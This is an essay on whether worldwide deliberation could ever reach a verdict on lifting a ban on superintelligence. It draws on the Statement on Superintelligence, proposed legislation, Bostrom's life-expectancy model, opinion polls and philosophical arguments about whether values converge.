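# Could the World Ever Decide Whether to Build Superintelligence?

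## The question and the argument that no verdict would come

Superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion and strategy. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it within the next decade. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners want to stop them, at least for now. Under one family of proposals, humanity would hold back, think the matter over, and go ahead only once it agreed that it should. But people have never agreed about morality, religion, or how much risk is worth running. If they went on disagreeing, a ban meant to be temporary could become permanent without anybody having decided that it should. The question is whether such deliberation could ever end in a decision.

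### What the word covers

The definition above is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Legislators have defined the term differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A British bill from the same month defines superintelligence by its effects rather than by comparison with humans. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill describes it as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because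 it can displace, subvert or get round the authorities. President Trump used the term more broadly, telling the United Nations that artificial intelligence as a whole will be renamed "super intelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

These differences determine what a ban would forbid. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argued that the American bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill covers any system with a single "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research, and its sponsors say today's models can do that. So two people can favour "a ban on superintelligence" and disagree about whether current products should be legal. The argument for waiting until humanity has decided concerns superintelligence in the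 stricter sense, meaning a system far more capable than people at nearly everything.

### The long reflection

The idea of waiting in order to think comes from moral philosophy. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then reflect, and only then try to realise its potential.

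*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from two interviews in which MacAskill explained his reasons. People in the past held abominable moral views with great confidence. Even Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally large mistakes, and that a civilisation about to spread to the stars would carry those mistakes with it. He imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, and compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The comparison roughly holds. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

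The proposed durations vary enormously. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and in his other interview MacAskill said "a million years or something". MacAskill based his figures on the size of the future at stake, not on an estimate of how long moral agreement takes, so they give no reason to expect that the time would be enough.

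He hoped the period would end with a "convergent goal" that people with very different values could all support. If some questions proved impossible to settle, he would accept a compromise in which one part of civilisation pursued art and flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss. He did not offer a procedure for declaring the reflection over, and he said its structure needed much more work.

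In MacAskill's picture, humanity already has vast intelligence at its disposal, and AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people keep the final judgement. Under a ban on superintelligence, people would have only limited AI tools to help them reflect, and rival states could still cheat. But the question would be narrower, since people would need to decide whether to build one technology, and that might not require a complete theory of value.

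Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that making the world safe enough for a long reflection would require momentous decisions, perhaps including whether to form a world government, that people were supposed to reflect on first. The EA Forum entry also attributes this objection to the economist Robin Hanson. It has some force here, because a worldwide ban that could hold for centuries looks like one of those decisions.

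### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known real proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it. The only other text is a short note on context.

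The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The prominent signatories listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the launch announcement that the institute's website dates to the following March, include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, several evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute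 also released an opinion poll at the launch.

The announcement also called for controllable AI tools that solve particular problems in health, energy and education. Together, the two requests come close to a reflection with limited tools. The Statement's aim is more modest than MacAskill's, since it only needs scientists to agree about safety and the public to go along, without anyone having to discover what is ultimately of value.

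The Statement sets no time limit and names no body to judge whether its conditions hold. Its defenders regard these omissions as normal. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, pointed out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Zvi signed the Statement and saw it as a way to make it common knowledge that many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, with the detailed policy to follow.

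Critics focused on the conditions for lifting the prohibition. The policy analyst Dean Ball said that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". The "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the clause was meant to win over people like Ball. A reader commenting on Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions, and concluded that they amounted to stopping AI "more or less forever". Russell, by contrast, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether readers see an ordinary safety rule or a permanent prohibition depends on whether they think anyone could ever meet the conditions.

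### Four options, and what counts as a verdict

The public debate contains four options. One is to build now, letting developers go ahead as soon as they are able. Trump's position is close to this. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quoted his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

A fixed-term delay ends on a set date. The usual example is a 2023 open letter, also from the Future of Life Institute, that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for "at least 6 months". Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the letter in a draft bill on data centres. The example is slightly imperfect because "at least" sets only a minimum length.

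The Statement asks for a conditional ban, which would last until stated conditions are met. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, together with a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written its rules. Campaigners for prohibition insist that a ban is different from a delay. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argued that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat, since the outcome would be the same.

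A "permanent" legal ban can still be repealed. Landes noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing the American prohibition would take another act of Congress. That is difficult, but it is an ordinary political task. Broad scientific consensus combined with strong public buy-in could well be harder to get. If so, a ban that could be lifted only under those conditions would outlast a permanent one, provided people took the conditions seriously.

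The options also differ in what happens if people never agree. A fixed delay runs out and building resumes, while a conditional ban stays in place and nobody builds.

A verdict is a decision by a recognised procedure that settles what will be done, whether or not everyone agrees with it. Suppose 200 states have accepted a rule that a two-thirds vote lifts the ban, and 140 of them vote to lift it. They have reached a verdict, even though 60 states opposed it. It would still be a verdict if the 140 had misjudged the science or if the public rejected it, though refusal on a large enough scale might keep anyone from acting on it.

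Even if everyone on Earth privately held the same correct opinion, there would be no verdict without a procedure to turn that opinion into a decision. A vote to keep the ban for ever would also be a verdict, but the sceptic has in mind a vote in which only 120 states support lifting it. The ban would then stay even though most states want it gone, and this could happen again every year.

### The argument for a permanent veto

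Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Moral and cultural disagreement about superintelligence would persist, however long people reflected.
2. No aggregation rule (a procedure that turns many people's rankings or judgements into one collective choice) can turn that disagreement into a choice that all have reason to accept.
3. No body has the authority to decide for everyone.
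4. Without a decision, the ban stays in force.

The reflection therefore works as a permanent veto, because the agreement needed to lift the temporary ban never comes.

Stocker's essay contains a version of premise 1. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he suggested that values can be worth choosing and still exclude one another, and that if so "no real agreement will be possible". His example is the classical and the Christian ideals of life, which remain unreconciled after two thousand years of shared history. The example is suggestive, but nobody in that time had anything like the conditions MacAskill describes. Evidence that moral views converge when people have ample time and good information would defeat the premise. So would the weaker finding that people who keep their different moralities still settle on the same one of the four options.

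Refuting premise 2 would require a rule that even the losers have reason to accept, or a compromise that leaves no outright losers. MacAskill suggested one such compromise, in which the ten billion people alive today each receive an equal share of the universe and then trade. It is less clear how anyone could divide up the decision to build a superintelligence, because one such system anywhere might affect everybody. A critic could also accept the premise but deny that it matters, because a verdict requires only a recognised procedure, which is a much lower standard than "a choice that all have reason to accept".

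Premise 3 would fail if some existing or possible institution had the right to decide for the world, or if states could settle the matter by treaty, each consenting for itself. A worldwide ban also binds everyone, and some body must have imposed it, so the sceptic has to explain why a body with the authority to start the ban would lack the authority to end it. One possible reply, on which much depends, is that forbidding a gamble with other people's lives takes less authority than permitting one.

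Premises 2 and 3 support each other. A fair rule can't settle the question if no one has the right to apply it, and on the sceptic's view, a body without a fair rule has no right to bind the people it overrules. So someone who accepts that disagreement will persist and that the ban stays by default has to answer both premises to resist the argument.

Premise 4 is about how the ban works, so the ban's wording could make it false. For example, a ban with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. A ban can also end because somebody breaks it. Stocker thought this likely during any long reflection, because if the first to defect stands to gain a great deal, each party expects the others to defect and has less reason to wait. The reader who called the Statement's conditions a more or less permanent ban also allowed that secret military work or visible progress in China could end it. In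 that case, the period of reflection ends without a verdict, and superintelligence arrives anyway.

The premise also assumes that a ban is already in force, but none was at the end of November 2026. Landes reported that both versions of the American bill were still in committee, though Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress. Reason reported that Casar was by then talking about a narrower bill against AI that improves itself. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced his bill without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged it unlikely to get much beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. More than seventy members of the two Houses had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did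 not consider a ban the right approach. Burnham hopes instead that the G20 countries will sign a compact on AI in November 2027.

By default, companies are currently allowed to build superintelligence, so a deadlock today favours the developers. If premises 1 to 3 are true, they count against starting a worldwide ban as much as against ending one.

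## What people disagree about

The sceptic's first premise is that disagreement about superintelligence would persist however long people reflected. How plausible that is depends on what they disagree about. They dispute facts, such as how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone and how fast safety research can lower that risk. They also dispute values, such as whether people who may never exist count, or whether human control over the future is worth keeping for its own sake. Two people who agree on all of that may still differ in how much risk they will accept. People's interests also differ, because an early launch would help some and harm others.

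People often don't distinguish between how likely they think disaster is and how much risk they would accept. Someone who calls superintelligence too dangerous may think disaster is very likely, or may think it unlikely but refuse to accept even a small chance of it.

### Bostrom's life-expectancy model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of their illness. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and the rest will die within decades unless medicine improves radically. A superintelligence that worked as intended might improve it that much.

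His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

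(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At exactly 97%, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would have had anyway.

The general condition is x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where x is the risk of launching, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, it would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

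### The same gamble with future people included

The model leaves out everyone born later. To include them, suppose that humanity, if it survives, lasts another T years at its present size, and that a year of a future person's life counts as much as anyone else's. For each person alive today, T further life-years are then at stake. Never launching gives 40 + T years and launching gives (1 − x) × (1,400 + T), so launching is better only if

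x < 1,360 / (1,400 + T)

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because some count future people and others don't. On the person-affecting view, which Bostrom's patient takes, building it is an excellent bet even at a 10% risk of extinction, since the patient can expect 1,260 more years of life with superintelligence and 40 without it. Someone who counts future people would reject that bet if she expects humanity to last more than about 12,200 years without superintelligence. If she expects it to last a million years, the highest risk she can accept is about 0.14%.

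This crude extension assumes that nothing else threatens humanity. If something else did, and superintelligence could prevent it, counting future people might favour a launch. The extension also considers only launching now or never launching. A person who cares about future generations would usually prefer to wait until the risk was much lower, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile.

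### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". He notes that nobody controls the launch date and that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by becoming a permanent ban. He added, in a reply to readers in the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more complicated view.

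In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds these disclaimers inadequate and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He objects that it counts only people alive today, and that it mostly measures their well-being and ignores their other preferences. He suggests that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the trade absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

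Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. This answers the charge that the model takes the choice away from people, but not Haggstrom's doubt that the model measures what people want.

Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model to guide policy, since under the model a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the gamble. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. That may be true, but the objection was about what governments should do.

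### Attitudes to risk and conflicting interests

The 97% figure also assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people feel this way, because few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. In later versions he makes each additional year worth less than the one before, using a figure from health economics. Applied to the simple model, with both lifespans treated as certain, this adjustment values a life of L years at L to the power 0.74 and lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. A much more cautious person, with a power of 0.1, would accept a risk of at most 30%. Two people can therefore disagree about how much risk to accept without either being wrong about the facts. Bostrom finds that risk aversion lengthens the best delay without changing the overall picture, but this holds only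 for the degrees of caution he tried.

People who share a moral outlook can still disagree because their interests differ. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everybody's life. A person with 5 years left would gain from a launch if the risk of dying from it were below 80%, while a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom writes that, in general, the old, sick and poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Some developers may have further reasons to hurry, such as profit or glory.

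How a state sees its interests depends partly on what it believes about the facts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium, and finds that a moratorium serves a state's own interest if losing control of AI would do enough harm relative to the other stakes. Governments act on the harm they expect, so evidence that changed their estimate could lead rivals to want the same policy even if they remained rivals.

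### What Americans have told pollsters

People often quote the poll published with the Statement on Superintelligence as 64% against 5%. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then said how it should be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 64% combines 30% who answered never and 34% who said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.

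The 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). But the full report puts support for development under current conditions at 16%, because it includes people content with normal business processes. It classes another 16% as ambiguous. Comparing 64% with 16% is fairer than comparing it with 5%. Hardin quotes Tegmark's claim at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race", which counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of racing.

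The 64% also combines the 30% who support a permanent ban with the 34% who support a conditional one, and neither group is a majority. Proof of safety might satisfy the 34%. It might also change the minds of those in the 30% who said never only because they think safety is impossible, but others may object on different grounds. When the pollsters asked about reasons not to build superhuman AI, 66% of respondents called possible human extinction a good reason, and 65% said the same of AI replacing human decision-making, which could happen even if AI killed nobody.

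Other polls show how much depends on the alternatives offered:

- In September 2023, 63% of 1,118 Americans said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.
- In June 2026, 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative put to them, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most prefer such measures to either an outright ban or no rules.
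- In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* gives the result as 68% in support and 25% against.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which very few wanted AI stopped completely. Most wanted it to slow down, yet most also thought the US must develop it faster than China.
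- In October 2026, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

A ban can be popular when the only other option is to oppose it, but less popular than safety standards when people can choose those instead. The question behind the 68% figure also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so some of those respondents may want only the pause.

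The polls give little sign that people choose according to how many years they have left. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, opponents of superhuman AI skewed older and supporters younger, the reverse of what Bostrom's model would predict from self-interest. Younger people are more negative about AI in general, however. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of people under 30 call it bad for society, against 53% of those 40 and over. Bostrom anticipated some mismatch, since age groups may hold different beliefs about the risk and people care about their relatives.

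Differences in opinion by occupation fit a self-interest explanation better. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. Yet the respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do were the most cautious. Of these, 72% wanted superhuman AI never built or built only once proven safe, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. That makes the AI workers' enthusiasm harder to explain by knowledge alone, though the survey can't show that their interests caused it.

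### The rest of the world, and the experts

All the polls above sampled Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. Wider surveys mostly cover AI in general rather than superintelligence. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is based on a survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the US between January and April 2025. In some of them, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the interviews were face-to-face. No more than 30% of respondents in any country were "more excited than concerned", according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, but only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa, in which just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five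 years.

Neither survey included China. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, in January 2026, but its questions covered general attitudes to AI and its military uses. None of these surveys shows how most of the world would choose among the four options.

Some differences that look cultural may be disputes about facts. People who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to support a ban, whatever their values. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers familiar with China's AI community described widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Interviewees from Germany and Britain reported similar doubts, though the sample was small and not random.

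Expert estimates of catastrophe do not settle the matter either. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. These are personal judgements, and surveys of experts depend on high response rates. In an older questionnaire, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) warned the 100 most cited AI researchers that the results would reflect the field's views only if nearly everybody answered.

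### What more evidence could settle

Evidence bears most directly on x, the probability that a launch kills everyone. If it showed that x was above 97%, people who hold the person-affecting view and people who count a million years of future people would both reject an immediate launch. If it showed that x was below 0.14%, both groups would accept one, at least if survival were the only concern. Between those values, people could agree on x and still disagree about whether to launch immediately.

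It would also be hard to measure x precisely. In one version of his model, Bostrom imagines safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 10% risk is eighteen times as likely to pass one test as a system with a 95% risk. But if the risk stayed fixed, a system with a 10% risk would be only about three times as likely to pass ten tests in a row as one with a 20% risk. Such tests could identify a very dangerous system, but they would be far too weak to reassure someone who would accept a risk of at most 0.14%.

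The speed of safety research is easier to observe, and it considerably affects how long a delay should be. If the risk today is 50%, the figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imply that the best choice for people now alive is to launch at once if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, to wait 9.4 years if it cuts it by 10% a year, and to wait 3.9 years if it cuts it by half each year. The wait is longest at the middle rate because very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. People who disagree about the right delay may therefore disagree only about the pace of research, and a few years of results could lead them to agree.

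No experiment could show that future people matter morally or that human control is valuable in itself, although people might change their minds about either after long reflection. People who agree on the odds could still disagree about how much risk to accept, though that question matters less as the risk approaches zero. Where people's interests conflict, better evidence about who would gain and who would lose might even deepen the disagreement, because some people who now favour a launch would discover that they stand to lose by it.

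## Whether values would converge after long reflection

A long reflection might change people's minds about questions of value that evidence can't settle. The sceptic's first premise would fail if reflection also led to convergence, meaning that different people arrived at the same moral view or at least the same choice.

People who hope that values would converge usually base that hope on idealized reflection, meaning thinking with full information, ample time, and no coercion or errors of reasoning. Philosophers have defined idealized reflection in several ways, and none of the main definitions guarantees agreement.

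### Three versions of idealized reflection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a person who starts from moral judgements she is confident of, such as that slavery is wrong, and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle clashes with a judgement, she revises whichever she trusts less, and she continues until her principles and judgements agree. Rawls called the result "reflective equilibrium". In its more demanding form, she must also have weighed the rival theories and the arguments for them. Rawls did not try to show that everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

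Ideal-observer theories describe a perfect judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knew all the facts, could vividly imagine everyone's experience, had no personal stake and was consistent, but was otherwise a normal human being. The theory gives a single answer only if all such observers would react alike.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes giving a superintelligence the goal of working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. Only a very powerful AI could carry out this plan, so it can't be used under a ban, but it still works as a definition of what people would want. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants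 box B.

Most moral questions are further from Fred's present wishes than that, and his extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable or contradict one another. Yudkowsky therefore counted only strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. Unlike under majority rule, a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing about a specific outcome. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop rather than guess. On this definition, a failure to converge leads to inaction, and lifting a ban would need more agreement than keeping it.

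A forum post about the proposal, *CEV*, argues that extrapolation makes agreement harder, because people's everyday wants are more alike than their ideals of who they would like to become. The post suggests finding the wishes people already share and extrapolating only those. That might produce a different result from extrapolating each person first, and Yudkowsky's definition would need a further argument for why one order is better.

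### Agreement on a theory and agreement on a choice

People could converge on a moral theory, for instance by all becoming utilitarians. Or they could keep their different theories and still agree on one of the four options, as when a Kantian and a utilitarian both want a ban until the risk is tiny. A verdict needs at most agreement on an option, which a later section examines.

Agreeing on a moral theory would not guarantee agreement on what to do either. Two utilitarians would disagree about whether to launch a superintelligence if one put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.01%. Full information would remove that difference, but real reflection during a ban might not, because nobody could observe a launch.

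### Reasons to expect convergence

The most direct argument for convergence rests on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. People who start with different guesses about the distance to the Sun end up agreeing because there is a distance to measure. If moral facts exist and careful thought can discover them, people who reflect for long enough should approach the same answers. Realism alone doesn't guarantee this, since humans might be unable to discover the facts.

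Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Critics replied that he had changed the theories, especially Kant's, to make them agree. Even if he was right, his three theories do not include the view that each act should have the best possible consequences. Supporters of that view might be the most willing to gamble on a launch, or the most opposed to it.

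The abolition of slavery is the usual historical example of values converging. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750 and is legal almost nowhere today, and hardly anyone who thinks about it wants it back. Some of the change came from moral argument. But Britain also pressed other countries to abolish the slave trade, so people reaching the same conclusion doesn't fully explain the worldwide result.

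Reflection should also remove factual errors. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. People dispute how much moral disagreement is of this kind, and the previous section's disagreement about future people would remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse on aiming at the good

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. Their standard requires people to aim at whatever is in fact best. A campaigner against poverty who believes her cause is best does not meet this standard if she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better.

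People with very different outlooks already agree in valuing health, wealth and freedom, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer will both support curing diseases. But if technology let each of them fully pursue their ideal, the first might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might regard as a loss.

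Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Forethought models this as a random walk in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for 100 times as long would leave them ten times as far apart.

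This model assumes that people reflect independently. In reality they argue with one another, which is partly why Yudkowsky's definition has them mature together. The model also assumes that no moral view attracts people more than any other, which believers in convergence deny. It shows how values could diverge but gives little reason to think they would.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are also cautious about moral progress. People today have modern values, so they naturally see the shift towards those values as an improvement. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries won wars, because those values suit industrial economies, or because trade rewards conformity. Any of these causes could end. Progress has also depended on oppressed groups campaigning for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were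 slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Better reasoning might not be enough to motivate people. Even if you would conclude after countless years of reflection that your partner's interests deserve no special weight, you might still buy your partner a birthday present today. Many people would reject the advice of a wiser version of themselves if it seemed alien, and some would accept only reflection that left their religion or ideology intact.

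### The argument from realism and anti-realism

Forethought's main argument covers both the possibility that moral facts exist and the possibility that they don't. Forethought thinks that if moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange. On one theory of motivation, believing that an act is wrong is enough to make a person somewhat reluctant to do it. People might then avoid learning moral truths that would turn them against their own interests. On the rival theory, people can believe an act is wrong and remain unmoved, so everybody might learn the truth and carry on as before.

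If there are no objective facts about value, as anti-realists hold, convergence would have to come from something people have in common. They might all defer to what they would prefer after ideal reflection. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives anti-realists roughly this reading of the "correct" view. But each person would also have to decide how to reflect: how much weight to give first intuitions, whether to value simplicity, how to resolve inconsistencies and how far to depart from her present preferences. People who settle these questions by their own preferences may settle them differently, and an anti-realist who appeals to an objective standard instead has accepted something close to what she denies.

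People would also start reflecting from very different values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether every cell in a large simulated grid will eventually switch off. It is hard to say how much more thinking each would need before they wanted the same things, or why they ever would.

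The argument is persuasive about the goal MacAskill and Moorhouse chose, but that goal is very demanding. They want people to converge closely enough to reach a future at least half as valuable as the best feasible one. On their account, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People don't need to settle that before deciding whether to launch a superintelligence, and they can reach a verdict without it being accurate.

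Yet their point about shared goods running out applies particularly well to superintelligence. People now agree on many improvements partly because nobody has the power to pursue one ideal of the good life to its limit. A superintelligence might provide that power, so deciding to build one could bring on disagreements that people have so far been able to ignore.

### Avoiding unwelcome moral truths

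In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib doubt that people could avoid moral truth for long. Someone who isolates himself to protect his beliefs may die without followers. To spread his beliefs, he has to talk to people, and any conversation might change his mind. If open exchange favours truth over ideas that are merely catchy, it should produce moral progress over time.

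The argument depends heavily on that condition. Religions and ideologies have often spread by conquest, or because their followers had many children and discouraged doubt, and a movement can send out missionaries while teaching them not to listen. But the argument has some force where people have to win over opponents to get anything done.

Goldstein and Salib's argument has less force under a conditional ban. A group that wants to keep the ban can refuse to listen to any argument for lifting it and still succeed without converts or new laws, provided that enough people do the same. The pressure that Goldstein and Salib describe would fall mainly on those who want to build, since they have to persuade others.

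Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the reflection to an artificial superintelligence that could do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. A ban on superintelligence would rule this out, but their objection also applies to any small group that reflects on behalf of everyone else. If the group's conclusions are very different from what most people believe, a liberal society would let the group argue for them but not impose them, and the group might struggle to convince anybody.

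### What surveys show

Survey evidence from ordinary people shows little sign that values are converging worldwide. Forethought cites Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's 2024 analysis of the World Values Survey, but says it has not vetted the paper. The survey questions a new representative sample in each country at each wave. The analysis covers 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and uses 40 questions about values that were asked in all seven waves. For each question, Jackson and Medvedev measured how much the national averages differed.

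The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32% to 49%. On the most divisive questions, the spread grew mostly in the earlier waves and then levelled off. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike.

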